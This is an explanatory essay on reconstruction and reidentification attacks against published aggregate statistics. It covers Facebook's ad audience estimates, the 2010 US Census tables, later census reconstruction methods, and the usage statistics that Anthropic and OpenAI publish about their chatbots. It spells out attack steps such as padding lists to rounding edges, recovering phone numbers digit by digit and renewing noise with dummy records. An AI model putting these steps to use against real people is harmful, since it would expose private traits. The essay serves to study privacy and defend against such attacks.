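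The researchers first used this boundary attack to find out who had visited a website. Facebook gave site owners a tracking pixel, a piece of code that gathered a site's visitors into an audience. To learn whether Anna is among them, the owner combines the visitors with longer and longer padding lists until the reported reach rises from, say, 930 to 940, which means the true count is just above the rounding threshold. The owner then excludes an audience containing only Anna. If the reported reach falls back to 930, she visited the site. Facebook would not run an advertisement for an audience of one, but it let advertisers include or exclude such an audience when combining several.

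Forty volunteers gave the researchers their email addresses, and 20 of them visited a test page. The attack correctly classified all 20 non-visitors and 18 of the 20 visitors. The other two visitors had browser extensions that blocked the tracking code, so Facebook had never added them to the audience.

Wider rounding would not have slowed the attacker much. Testing every list length to find a bucket's edge takes at most about as many lists as the bucket is wide. But because the answers never fall as a list grows, the attacker can instead test a length halfway through the interval, discard the half that cannot contain the edge, and repeat. This takes about seven tries for a bucket width of 100 and about ten for a width of 1,000.

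### From an email address to a phone number

Venkatadri and colleagues also found people's phone numbers from their email addresses, using the overlap between two audiences. Facebook compared only audiences of at least 1,000 people. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Anna's phone number begins with 2, and uploads two lists:

- The first contains 1,949 padding records and every possible phone number that begins with 2.
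- The second contains the same 1,949 padding records, 50 other people and Anna's email address.

Assume for now that every padding record matches an account and that none of these people has a number on the first list. The second audience has exactly 2,000 people and is the smaller of the two, so Facebook rounds the overlap to the nearest 100. If Anna's number doesn't begin with 2, the overlap is the 1,949 people used as padding, and Facebook reports 1,900. If it does, Facebook recognizes her in both lists, so the overlap is 1,950 and Facebook reports 2,000.

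Many voter records match no account, so the attacker cannot calculate in advance how many records to use. The researchers tried lists with 1,749 to 1,949 padding records, found the length at which the overlap was about to change, and added the email address to that list.

The attack finds the remaining digits in the same way, so a seven-digit number takes 70 comparisons, ten for each digit. By the counting limit, any method needs at least 24 two-way answers to identify one of ten million numbers. The attack therefore uses less than three times the minimum, even though Facebook rounded every answer to a multiple of 100.

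The researchers tested the attack on a small sample of 22 friends and relatives who had Facebook accounts. They found the phone numbers of 11 of the 14 people from the Boston area and all eight of those from France. None of the three failures was due to the rounding. One person had never given Facebook a number, and two had given more than one, so several digits fitted the same position. Uploading lists of all the French phone numbers took about a week, but an attacker can reuse them for any number of targets. After that, each successful search took less than 20 minutes.

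Their last attack recovered phone numbers from a group of people without knowing anybody's email address. The attacker starts with an audience of a site's visitors and pads it until its size is just above a rounding edge. The attacker then excludes every phone number that begins with 0, then every number that begins with 1, and so on. Each time the reported reach drops, at least one visitor has a number with that first digit. The attacker then tests the second digits that could follow, and continues until the numbers are complete. Fourteen volunteers visited a test page, but the attack could not work on four because they blocked the tracking code, did not use Facebook daily or had not given it a phone number. In about an hour, the attack produced the full numbers of nine of the other ten, and the tenth had several numbers on file.

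Facebook rounds larger audiences more coarsely, but the attacker can divide them into smaller groups. Facebook would round the reach of 8,000 visitors to the nearest 100. About 800 of them would have a phone number ending in any given digit, and Facebook would round that count to the nearest 10.

None of these attacks required buying an advertisement, and the targets could not notice them. The team tested only Facebook, but other platforms had similar features. Facebook's minimum for a custom audience was 20 people, while Twitter's was 500 and Google's was 1,000. The researchers did not expect larger minimums to help much, since attackers can pad an audience to meet any minimum.

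### The first repair

Venkatadri and colleagues considered several defences and found that most would only make the attack harder. If Facebook looked for suspicious lists or limited the number of questions, attackers could spread their work over many accounts. They could also get around fresh random noise in every answer by repeating the question. The researchers calculated that 45 answers about each of two audiences would be enough to tell their sizes apart with 99 per cent confidence if the noise were a random whole number from 0 to 19.

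They proposed changing how Facebook counts instead. If Facebook stopped recognizing duplicates across different kinds of identifier, an email address and a phone number would count as two people even if both belonged to Anna, so the count would no longer reveal whether they were linked. They proved that this change blocks any inference from one identifier to another, but it would also overstate the size of some audiences.

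Facebook took a stricter route and stopped giving any size for audiences that combined different kinds of identifier. Steve Weis, who had worked on the response at Facebook, later explained the reasoning in a talk, *Addressing Privacy Risks of Targeted Advertising*. He said Facebook ruled out double-counting because overstated audiences might get it sued. It also couldn't set a workable limit on queries, because ordinary advertisers create so many audiences. Facebook intended the fix as a stopgap, and even this narrow change led hundreds of customers to ask about their missing estimates.

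### Noise that the attacker could renew

Facebook also changed its rounding. In early 2018 the marketing agency Reshift Media quoted a notice in which Facebook told advertisers to expect "minor variance" in audience sizes and raised the minimum for reach estimates to 1,000. A 2019 follow-up by Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues, *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, examined the new estimates. During their experiments, which ended before March 2018, Facebook's programming interface still returned values as low as 20.

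The estimates no longer rose steadily. A list of 77 phone numbers had a reach of 70, and after the researchers added three more numbers it had a reach of 50. They concluded that Facebook now calculated each estimate in three steps:

1. It rounded the true count to a multiple of 2.
2. It added noise, drawn evenly from 20 consecutive whole numbers.
3. It rounded the result to a multiple of 10.

Facebook derived the noise from the uploaded list, so uploading the same list again returned the same noise and revealed nothing new. Korolova had warned in 2011 that a company that reuses noise must reliably recognize when two campaigns are the same. Facebook's noise depended on every record in the list, including those that matched nobody. The researchers therefore added impossible phone numbers, with 20 digits after the Italian country code. Each addition produced new noise without changing the true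 count.

With 50 of these dummy numbers, each in its own audience, Venkatadri and colleagues could form 1,225 different pairs. They combined each pair with the list under test and got 1,225 answers with different noise in about 20 minutes. They then looked for the edge of the first rounding step, where one more person moves the hidden count up by 2. Such a move shifts 2 of the 20 possible noise values out of the lowest reported number, so that number should appear about 123 times fewer in 1,225 answers. When the hidden count stayed the same, the frequency never varied by more than 60, so the researchers treated a drop of more than 90 as proof that the new record belonged to an active user. They checked the method on five of their own phone numbers and email addresses and on a set of dummies, and it classified all of them correctly. (Noise added before rounding can even help an attacker, because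 it moves answers across the edges often enough for their average to follow the true count.)

This attack determined only whether a phone number or email address belonged to an active Facebook user, which is a form of membership inference. The researchers used it to investigate Facebook. One of them gave Facebook a new phone number only for two-factor authentication, and 22 days later advertisers could use that number to target its owner. Facebook closed their report on the method, calling the behaviour "extremely low risk".

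### Removal, return and ranges

In March 2018 the team at Northeastern University reported a more serious leak. Facebook's first fix did not stop it, because the attacker needs only one kind of identifier. According to MarTech's *Facebook will no longer show audience reach estimates for Custom Audiences*, the attacker adds a person's email address to a list at the edge of a rounding step, then restricts the audience to women. If the estimate goes up, Facebook has the person recorded as a woman. The same test would work for each of about 1,200 attributes, roughly half of which came from data brokers. Facebook suspended reach estimates for all custom audiences that week.

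Weis explained that this leak was harder to repair because an attribute is often a single yes or no. A phone number takes dozens of answers to recover, so limiting questions at least delays the attacker. The company had to decide which attributes were too sensitive to support. An interest in cancer therapies, for example, is more sensitive than an interest in cancer charities, and some attributes that are harmless in one country are dangerous in another.

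Facebook began restoring the estimates in July 2019. AdExchanger's *Facebook Is Reinstating Reach Estimates In Custom Audiences* lists three changes: more complex rounding, better detection of misuse, and limits on the number of audiences and automated requests per account. Facebook did not explain the new rounding, and Weis, who had left the company by then, said he had no idea what the protections were. Facebook also said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, though MarTech doubted the company could have known.

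Facebook changed its audience estimates to ranges in 2021 for reasons unrelated to privacy. Gupta (2021), announcing the change for Facebook in *Updates to Potential Reach and pre-campaign estimates*, cited "metric consistency", since some of the company's other forecasts were already ranges. AdExchanger's *Facebook is updating its pre-campaign audience estimates to be less specific* suggested another motive, a lawsuit in which small businesses accused Facebook of inflating its audience numbers.

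Meta, as the company is now called, still publishes ranges. Meta's *Ad Account Reachestimate*, a page for developers last updated in April 2026, describes a lower and an upper bound for each estimate. For some businesses, Meta gives no estimates for custom audiences and returns −1 instead. It also rejects requests from accounts that make too many. An example in Meta's *Custom Audience* gives an approximate count of 5,000 with bounds of 4,900 and 5,100. The descriptions of these bounds do not explain how Meta calculates them or whether it adds noise. If Meta puts a fixed margin around a rounded number, the range reveals as much as that number, and an attacker could look for the points where the range changes in the same way. The limits on requests would slow this search without reducing what it could reveal.

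### What the attack needed

The attackers could add records at will. Without added records, removing one person changes the published answer for only about one count in ten if buckets are 10 wide, and one in a hundred if they are 100 wide. Readers of a company's annual report normally can't add records, but a chatbot's users can add conversations, which might also let them push a topic over a minimum cluster size.

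The attackers could also ask repeatedly and choose which groups to compare. A single rounded number does not show how far the true count is from the point where the rounded number changes. The attackers found that point by changing the list and asking again, and then needed at least one more answer to test the target.

Finally, the answers were deterministic. In 2017 the same count always gave the same number, so one comparison was enough. The noise that Facebook added later was also deterministic, because it depended only on the uploaded list. Attackers could change the list without changing the count, which weakened this defence.

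## Census tables and small sets of published counts

Readers of a census can work out many of the individual records if the tables are detailed enough, even though they can't choose their own groups or ask again, as the researchers who attacked Facebook's audience estimates could. The best evidence comes from US Census Bureau researchers, who attacked the Bureau's own tables from the 2010 census. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe the attack and answer several years of criticism in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*.

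The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people it counted in 2010. Many describe a single census block, a small area usually bounded by features such as streets or streams. An inhabited block has about 50 residents on average, and some have only one. To protect people, the Bureau first swapped the locations of some households, so an unusual family might appear in the wrong block. It then counted the people in the swapped file exactly.

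The Bureau kept the swapped file confidential. When it released individual records, it gave out only a 10 per cent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It applied neither rule to tables because it assumed that counts reveal less than records do.

### Turning tables into equations

Most block tables sort people into age ranges such as 25–29 and 30–34, but one gives single years of age for children and teenagers. Together, these tables sort people into 38 age groups: one for each year up to 21, then ranges of two to five years, then 85 and over. Tables for census tracts, which typically have between 1,200 and 8,000 residents, give single years of age up to 99.

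The attacker's unknowns are the numbers of people of each type in a block. Two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 combinations of races and a yes or no for Hispanic origin make 9,576 possible types. Every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, so it gives the attacker an equation.

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, a critique of the Bureau's work, go through an example from Manhattan. One block had 50 women aged 22–24, of whom 44 were White, five were Asian and one was of some other race. Another table counts 43 White women of that age who were not Hispanic, and another counts two Hispanic women of that age. The block had no Hispanic Asian residents of any age. If *x* stands for the number of Hispanic women aged 22–24 of each race, then

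$$x_{\text{White}} + 43 = 44, \qquad x_{\text{Asian}} = 0, \qquad x_{\text{White}} + x_{\text{Asian}} + x_{\text{Other}} = 2.$$

The only solution is one White woman, no Asian women and one woman of another race. The attacker can now list the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of all 50 women, although no single table combined all four.

Reconstructing other blocks requires a computer. Abowd and colleagues used integer programming to solve all the equations at once. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, with about 5 billion independent counts, or 16 for each person in the country. For each area, they took the first solution the software found.

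### How many solutions fit

The first solution might be wrong if others fit equally well, so Abowd and colleagues calculated, for every block, the largest share of records that could differ between two fitting solutions. This share was zero in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, meaning only one solution was possible. These blocks had 97 million residents, or about 22 each on average. The calculation uses only published figures, so an attacker can also use it to identify the blocks with only one solution.

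Elsewhere the solutions couldn't differ much either. Across the whole country, at most 20.1 per cent of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file, and only in race or ethnicity. Using more tables reduces the uncertainty. An earlier version of the attack, which left out two of the tables, found single solutions covering 83 million people instead of 97 million.

All of these results are for the 38 age groups. Within a group that spans several years, the attacker usually can't be sure of a person's exact age. Abowd and colleagues also compare the reconstruction with people's original answers, before swapping. They find that 91.9 per cent of the reconstructed records agree with an original record in the same block on every attribute when ages are grouped, but only 46.6 per cent do when single years of age are used.

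Swapping explains part of the remaining error. With grouped ages, the swapped file itself matches 96.4 per cent of the original records overall but only 74 per cent in blocks of fewer than ten people, so swapping protected the smallest blocks much more.

Grouping the ages did hide most adults' exact ages, then, but the exact counts of each group were enough for the reconstruction.

### From records to people

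A reconstructed record has no name, so an attacker who wants to attach one needs a list of named people with their addresses, sexes and dates of birth. Abowd and colleagues tried two lists. One combined commercial databases that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011. The other represented what a very well-informed attacker might know, and gave the correct block, sex and age of everyone whom the Bureau could reliably identify in its own census responses.

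For each person on a list, the researchers looked for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and exact age. If they found none, they accepted a record in the same age group. They then compared that record's race and ethnicity with the person's census response. The re-identification figures therefore include matches on exact age and matches on age group.

| | Commercial list | Census-quality list |
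|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| People matched to a record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Confirmed matches | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Confirmed, as a share of matches | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Same share if the attacker guesses the block's commonest race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% |

The critics' best argument comes from the last row, where guessing did slightly better than the reconstruction with the commercial list and almost as well with the better list.

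### Is it better than guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) and Francis (2022) argued that the attack does no better than guesswork. Abowd and colleagues accept this for the national totals, but not that it made the tables safe. Neighbours often have the same race and ethnicity, so a guess is usually right about people who resemble their neighbours. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Such a guess is not a breach, because that figure supports it even for a resident who never answered the census.

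The people at risk are those who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues looked at residents of blocks with only one solution who were the only person of their sex and age group in the block, and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. The census had 3.4 million such people. With the census-quality list, the attack found a record for 2.4 million of them and gave the right race and ethnicity for 2.3 million, or 95 per cent of those matched. It found no record for the rest, and publishing the whole swapped file would not have allowed any more of them to be matched.

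Guessing the commonest answer was right for 2.5 per cent of the people in this group, but that guess is bound to fail for people selected because they don't fit it. A fairer comparison is a guess that picks each answer as often as it occurs in the block, and this was right 20 per cent of the time. The attack's advantage over it is still enormous. (An outside attacker would have to pick targets by their reconstructed race, not their true one, so the attacker's success rate could differ somewhat from 95 per cent.)

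One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 Black and four White, and only one set of 16 records fits its census tables. Those records include only one man aged 67–69, and he is White. Anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could learn how he had answered the question about race, unless the Census Bureau had swapped his household's records with another's.

Reconstructed records can also match real ones by chance. Suppose a block has 100 residents spread evenly over 160 combinations of sex and single year of age. An invented person with a random sex and age has about a 47 per cent chance of matching at least one resident. Abowd and colleagues object that Ruggles and Van Riper let many invented people match the same resident. If each resident can match only one invented person, the rate in this example falls to about 37 per cent, which is still high for guesswork.

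The critics are therefore right to be unimpressed by the 46.6 per cent agreement on single years of age. Muralidhar and Ruggles add that Muralidhar had found reconstructing exact ages to be little better than assigning them at random. But chance can't explain the results for grouped ages in the same way, because the tables give the number of men and women of each age group in each block, so the attacker doesn't have to guess those numbers. Chance also plays no part in proving that a block has only one solution.

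### Do the matches identify anyone?

Muralidhar and Ruggles also argue that the Bureau's way of confirming matches is circular. They imagine a block with ten women aged 22–24, all White and not Hispanic. The Bureau's procedure would assign ten names to the ten identical records at random. It would then confirm all ten matches, because the names came from the attacker's list and the other details are the same for everyone. They say that only 17.4 per cent of people are unique by sex and age group, so close to 80 per cent of the claimed matches are arbitrary. Abowd and colleagues put the share of people who are unique in their block at 44 per cent when exact ages count too.

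This is a good reason not to treat the total of 208.5 million as the number of people identified. In the example, the attacker can't tell which record belongs to which woman, but knows the race and ethnicity of all ten. Whether that is a breach depends on whether a neighbour's answers would have supported the same guess. The objection doesn't affect the result for the 3.4 million, since each was the only person of their sex and age group in the block.

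Another complaint is that the reconstruction was too easy to be called an attack. Muralidhar and Ruggles say that simple arithmetic recovers everyone in 88 per cent of inhabited blocks. They think the Bureau knew this in 2010 and judged the risk of identifying anyone to be small. Their figure is higher than the Bureau's 70 per cent, perhaps partly because they put everyone of two or more races into one category. Abowd and colleagues reply that an attack is more worrying if anyone can do it by hand.

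Muralidhar and Ruggles have a stronger argument when they say that nobody has documented an outsider identifying a real person from these tables. The Bureau showed only that an outsider could do it.

Published statistics could also reveal more sensitive facts than race and ethnicity, which some people doubt are sensitive enough to matter. *Research highlights*, by a privacy blogger who writes as Ted, cites two studies of this risk. Keyes and Flaxman showed how an attacker might find transgender people by reconstructing the records from successive releases and looking for someone whose reported gender had changed. Steed, Qing and Wu showed that public statistics could reveal which households in subsidized housing were breaking occupancy rules, for which a landlord could evict them.

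### Ranking records by confidence

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's objection that many databases may fit the same figures fails for the 97 million people in blocks with a single solution. It is more serious in other blocks, where an attacker with several solutions doesn't know which records are correct. To identify the likelier records, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, run a randomized reconstruction many times and rank records by how often they appear.

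Each run starts with an invented dataset and adjusts it step by step until its statistics come close to the published ones. If the runs were random draws from all the datasets that fit, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, a record's frequency would equal its probability of being in the real data. Dick and colleagues say this assumption is generally unrealistic and that they have no formal evidence for it, so the evidence for the ranking comes from experiments.

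They tested it on synthetic census records the Bureau had made to resemble the 2010 data, using one tract from each state. The tract tables give single years of age, and a reconstructed record counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the synthetic records. When they left out which block each person lived in, more than 90 per cent of the top-ranked records were correct, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct records in the tract. The success rate fell further down the list, as expected if the ranking works.

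To address the objection about guesswork, Dick and colleagues also compared the attack with guesses based on the populations of the whole country, the state and the county. The attack did better than all three, but worse than a guess based on half of the tract's own residents, whose records they had set aside. Few attackers would have such good information, and the attack did better than this guess too when it started from the same records. Its success therefore comes from the published statistics and not just from knowing what sort of people live in the area.

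### What the Bureau did next

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, explain that the system first adds random noise to all the data and then adjusts the results so that certain figures are exact. These figures include the population of each state, which the Constitution requires the Bureau to publish as counted, and the number of housing units in each block.

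Abowd and colleagues ran the same attack on the 2010 data under the new system and under two simpler forms of swapping. The last column of the table shows the results for the group of 3.4 million people when the attacker has the census-quality list.

| Protection | Reconstructed records that agree with the originals (grouped ages) | Correct inferences, as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| As published in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
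| Swapping 5 per cent of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50 per cent of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all homes protected these people much less and made most of the statistics far less accurate.

Muralidhar and Ruggles think the new system delivers neither privacy nor accuracy. They list absurd results in the 2020 tables, such as blocks with children but no adults, and point out that the Bureau raised ε from 4.2 to 39.91 for the tables about individuals after users complained about accuracy. At 39.91, the formal limit allows one person's data to make a result about 200 million billion times as likely. The noise still defeated the attack that Abowd and colleagues tested, but the formal guarantee gives little assurance against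 a better attack.

*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau in June 2026 from using statistical noise to protect privacy. While the ban is in force, the Bureau can't repeat in 2030 the noise-based method it used in 2020, and it is not yet clear what will replace it. Bureau officials have conceded that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), warns of losses to the data that health researchers use.

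One alternative is to withhold small counts, as the Bureau did in 1980. Abowd and colleagues found that the 1980 rules would blank out up to 87.7 per cent of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts. Even then, the rules would not withhold the extra cells needed to stop people from working out the missing counts by subtraction.

### Proving single facts when many solutions fit

The attack on the 2010 census used tables that combine sex, age, race and ethnicity in great detail. The Bureau published less detailed combinations for households. Muralidhar and Ruggles predicted that an attacker trying to reconstruct family relationships would find many solutions. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they tested household tables on synthetic census data. In all 500 blocks they tried, at least two different sets of households fitted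 the tables.

They then looked for facts that are the same in every solution. For example, if a block's tables show one rented home, one rented home with a Black householder, and one rented home with four residents, all three counts must refer to the same home. The attacker then knows for certain that the block has exactly one rented home with a Black householder and four residents, even without knowing anything about the other homes.

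Liu and colleagues automated this reasoning in two steps:

1. The attacker finds up to 100 different solutions and lists the claims that hold in all of them, such as "exactly one household has these characteristics". A claim that fails in any solution can't be certain, so this removes most of the candidates.
2. For each remaining claim, the attacker asks the software for a solution in which the claim is false. If none exists, the claim must be true of the real data.

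The second step is the same test that exposed Anna and Ben in the team of four, applied to a description instead of a named person. An attacker who recognizes a household from part of the description learns the rest.

Each household had ten characteristics, including its size, whether it rented or owned, and the householder's age group and race. No table combined more than four of them. In over 80 per cent of blocks, Liu and colleagues could still prove a claim that used at least six characteristics to single out one household. In about 40 per cent, they could do so with eight. They also calculated the probability that each claim would hold for a random set of households from the same tract or state. The median probability was usually below 2 per cent, so a well-informed guesser would rarely have made the same claims.

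The statistics were "limited" only relative to the size of the problem. Each block had 621 counts, or about 62 per household in a typical block of ten households. Most counts were zeros, which are informative because each one rules out every household of a certain kind. To see what the small counts contributed, Liu and colleagues removed them from 250 blocks of ten households each.

| Counts removed | Share of all counts | Households singled out by six characteristics (of 2,500) |
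|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 669 |
| All the ones | 3.4% | 249 |
| All the zeros | 90.9% | 460 |
| All the zeros and ones | 94.3% | 47 |

Removing every count below 2 eliminated more than nine-tenths of the original successes, but not all of them. The test may slightly overstate how well suppression works, because Liu and colleagues dropped the counts entirely, whereas a reader who knew the rule could infer that each blank was 0 or 1.

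If the Bureau had published the counts in bands of ten, nearly every count in a block of ten households would have appeared as 0–9, and the attacker would have learned almost nothing from them. The same bands would give less protection in larger areas.

### One statistic for every four people

Mao and colleagues' attack, DeSIA, needs far fewer statistics, but it is designed to infer only one fact about one person. In their main experiment, they published one count for every four people, so a dataset of 460 people would have 115 counts. They drew these counts at random from the Bureau's block tables. The fact to be inferred was whether the target was Hispanic, which they assigned by coin toss.

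DeSIA first checks whether the counts allow only one answer, as in the second step of Generate-then-Verify. It adds one equation to those from the counts, requiring exactly one person to have the target's combination of sex, age and race.

If both answers are possible, DeSIA estimates which is more likely. The attacker builds 20,000 practice datasets, each containing the target and a random selection of similar people, and sets the target's secret in each by coin toss. The attacker then calculates the same counts for every practice dataset, trains a simple statistical model to predict the secret from them, and gives the model the real counts.

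Mao and colleagues report the results in two ways. The first is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack gives a random Hispanic target a higher score for being Hispanic than a random non-Hispanic target. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. DeSIA's AUC was 0.75. Dick and colleagues' method, adapted to the same task, reached 0.64, and the Bureau's method reached 0.63.

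An average like this can hide a few people who are badly exposed, so Mao and colleagues also tested the attack at a setting where it wrongly labelled only one in 1,000 non-Hispanic people as Hispanic. It still identified 14 per cent of the Hispanic people. Because half of the targets were Hispanic, more than 99 per cent of its Hispanic labels were correct.

The attack's picks would be less reliable for a rare secret. If only one person in 100 had the secret and the error rates stayed the same, just under 60 per cent of the people the attack picked out would actually have it. That might be good enough for an attacker who wanted to harm someone.

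Some of the success came from people whose secret the equations fully determined. Without those people, the AUC fell to 0.67 and the share found at the cautious setting fell to 6 per cent. The remaining people were still at risk, even though no calculation could prove anything about them.

The attacker in these tests started with a lot of information. It knew the target's other attributes, that nobody else shared them, and the size of the dataset, and it had a large collection of similar records. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned a tenth of the residents of each of ten large blocks to the secret dataset and made the rest available to the attacker. The similar records therefore came from the target's neighbours, and an attacker with national data instead would probably do worse.

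DeSIA was also weaker on the American Community Survey, a large sample survey run by the Census Bureau. The task was to infer whether someone earned more than $50,000 from published counts that covered one or two attributes at a time, with ages in five-year ranges. The other methods also did worse than on the census data, and DeSIA still beat them. Mao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to less informative counts. Counts that combine only two attributes cover larger groups and fewer kinds of groups, so they reveal less about any one person. The five-year ranges probably aren't the main reason, because the census block tables group most ages in a similar way.

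All of these experiments used ranges for ages but exact counts. Mao and colleagues came closer to testing inexact counts when they added random noise to the census figures and rounded the results to whole numbers. DeSIA became less accurate but still did better than the other methods, while the Bureau's method did little better than random guessing once the noise was large.

An attacker could adapt DeSIA to published ranges without changing its basic design. The equations would become upper and lower bounds, and the attacker would convert the counts from the practice datasets to the same ranges before training the model. The model could then learn from any count whose range sometimes changes with the target's answer, but few would change if the ranges were wide and the groups small.

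## Published counts of how people use Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI publish far fewer figures per user of their chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT, than the roughly 16 counts per person in the 2010 census tables. The census tables sorted people by sex, age and address, which neighbours often know, while the companies mostly sort conversations by topic and purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. To protect users, the companies rely mainly on a minimum group size and little on ranges. Many of their figures are exact counts from a random sample of conversations.

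### From a conversation to a published cluster

Anthropic studies conversations with a tool that it introduced in 2024 as Clio and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The instructions tell Claude to leave out names, contact details and all other proper nouns.
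3. Clio groups similar answers to open-ended questions into clusters. It converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then applies k-means, a standard method for finding groups of nearby points.
4. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude names and describes each remaining cluster after reading 50 answers from inside it and 50 similar ones from outside it. The instructions again rule out private details.
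6. Claude rereads the descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Multiple-choice questions need no clusters, so Clio just counts the answers. Analysts see the descriptions and the numbers but not the conversations. (Anthropic's safety staff also run Clio without the minimum sizes and can trace the results to accounts, but only a few authorized employees can see those results.)

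Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of the text on 5,000 conversations by having Claude score each piece of text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the text could identify an individual, and 3 means that it might narrow the search to a few thousand people. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the second step, about 1.5 per cent did, and no finished cluster description scored below 4. Claude's scores were correct on 98 per cent of 1,237 examples with known answers.

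This test covered only the wording of the descriptions. Even when a description is harmless, someone may be able to subtract the number published beside it from another count and learn about an individual. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to rich text. That is a fair reason for the descriptions, but it applies much less to the counts of multiple-choice answers. Anthropic could add noise to those counts, much as the Census Bureau did in 2020.

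### The Economic Index files

Anthropic's main regular release is the Economic Index, which matches conversations to work tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of nearly 20,000 tasks. For the first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched one million conversations to these tasks and counted a task as present only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a "privacy threshold of 15".

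These minimums apply to the sample, so the real groups are larger. If the sample were 1 per cent of all conversations, 15 sampled conversations would stand for about 1,500.

The Index has become more detailed. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its protections. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 150 countries and the US states, and the January 2026 edition added regions of other countries.

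Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for that edition explains how to read the files. Each row gives one number for one place and one category. Some categories combine a task with one other facet, such as whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. With invented numbers, the rows for one task might look like this:

| Place | Category | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | Plan lessons | 1,000 |
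| Worldwide | Plan lessons, for work | 702 |
| Worldwide | Plan lessons, for coursework | 291 |
| Worldwide | Plan lessons, not classified | 7 |

The row for personal use is missing because its count fell below the minimum. The label "not classified" covers both the conversations that Anthropic withheld for privacy and those that Claude couldn't classify. A reader can therefore tell that at most seven people's conversations about lesson plans were personal, but not exactly how many.

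For numeric facets, such as how long the task would take a person without AI, the files give the mean, median and standard deviation, plus a count for each range of values.

The documentation also gives minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region. Anthropic applies these minimums only when it combines the usage data with outside economic data. It also publishes the raw file, which can include places with fewer conversations because the minimums don't apply to it.

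Anthropic's September 2025 report includes a chart of how far people delegate each task to Claude, in which shares withheld for privacy are plotted as 0 per cent. An attacker who took those zeros literally would rule out conversations that exist.

### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts for *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's most detailed account of ordinary use. Software removed personal details from the messages before a language model sorted them into categories, and no researcher read them.

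Most of the results are shares of a few broad categories. For example, 1.9 per cent of the 1.1 million messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. After rounding, that percentage could represent any number of messages between about 20,350 and 21,450, so a single user has almost no chance of changing it. The figure is therefore safe even though the topic is sensitive.

Another part of the study carried more risk because it used employment information that an attacker could also look up. Chatterji and colleagues linked about 130,000 users to this public information to find out how use varies with education and occupation. They ran the analysis in a data clean room, a system that prevents analysts from seeing the linked records and returns only aggregate statistics, in this case for groups of at least 100 users.

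That minimum is 20 times the five accounts that Anthropic required for a task in 2025. The increase makes it much less likely that everyone in a group shares a secret, or that a reader can name all its members. Like any minimum size, it does not stop a difference attack, but readers of the published study can't request their own figures, and its few broad groups give them little to subtract.

### Recovering a withheld count

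Anthropic acknowledges in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that readers can sometimes work out a figure it has withheld. In its example, Claude has rated the user's frustration in each conversation in a cluster of 100. Anthropic reports that 70 per cent were "low" and 29 per cent "medium", but withholds the figure for "high" because too few users are in that category. Readers can work out that the remaining 1 per cent is exactly one conversation.

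The same percentages reveal less about a larger cluster. If Anthropic rounds to whole percentages, 70 per cent of 1,000 conversations could be anywhere from 695 to 704, and 29 per cent could be anywhere from 285 to 294. The two categories together therefore contain 980 to 998 conversations, leaving 2 to 20 in neither.

| Conversations in the cluster | "Low" (70%) | "Medium" (29%) | Left for "high" |
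|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 29 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 695–704 | 285–294 | 2–20 |
| 10,000 | 6,950–7,049 | 2,850–2,949 | 2–200 |

A reader who knew that the minimum was 15 conversations could not safely narrow the middle range to 2–14 if there were also a minimum number of accounts, because 18 conversations by four people would then be missing too.

Rounding helps only if nobody can get the exact counts. The raw Economic Index file contains exact counts, so a reader can subtract 702 and 291 from 1,000 and get 7. The same subtraction would work for a million conversations. People are protected there because the 7 may include conversations that Claude couldn't classify.

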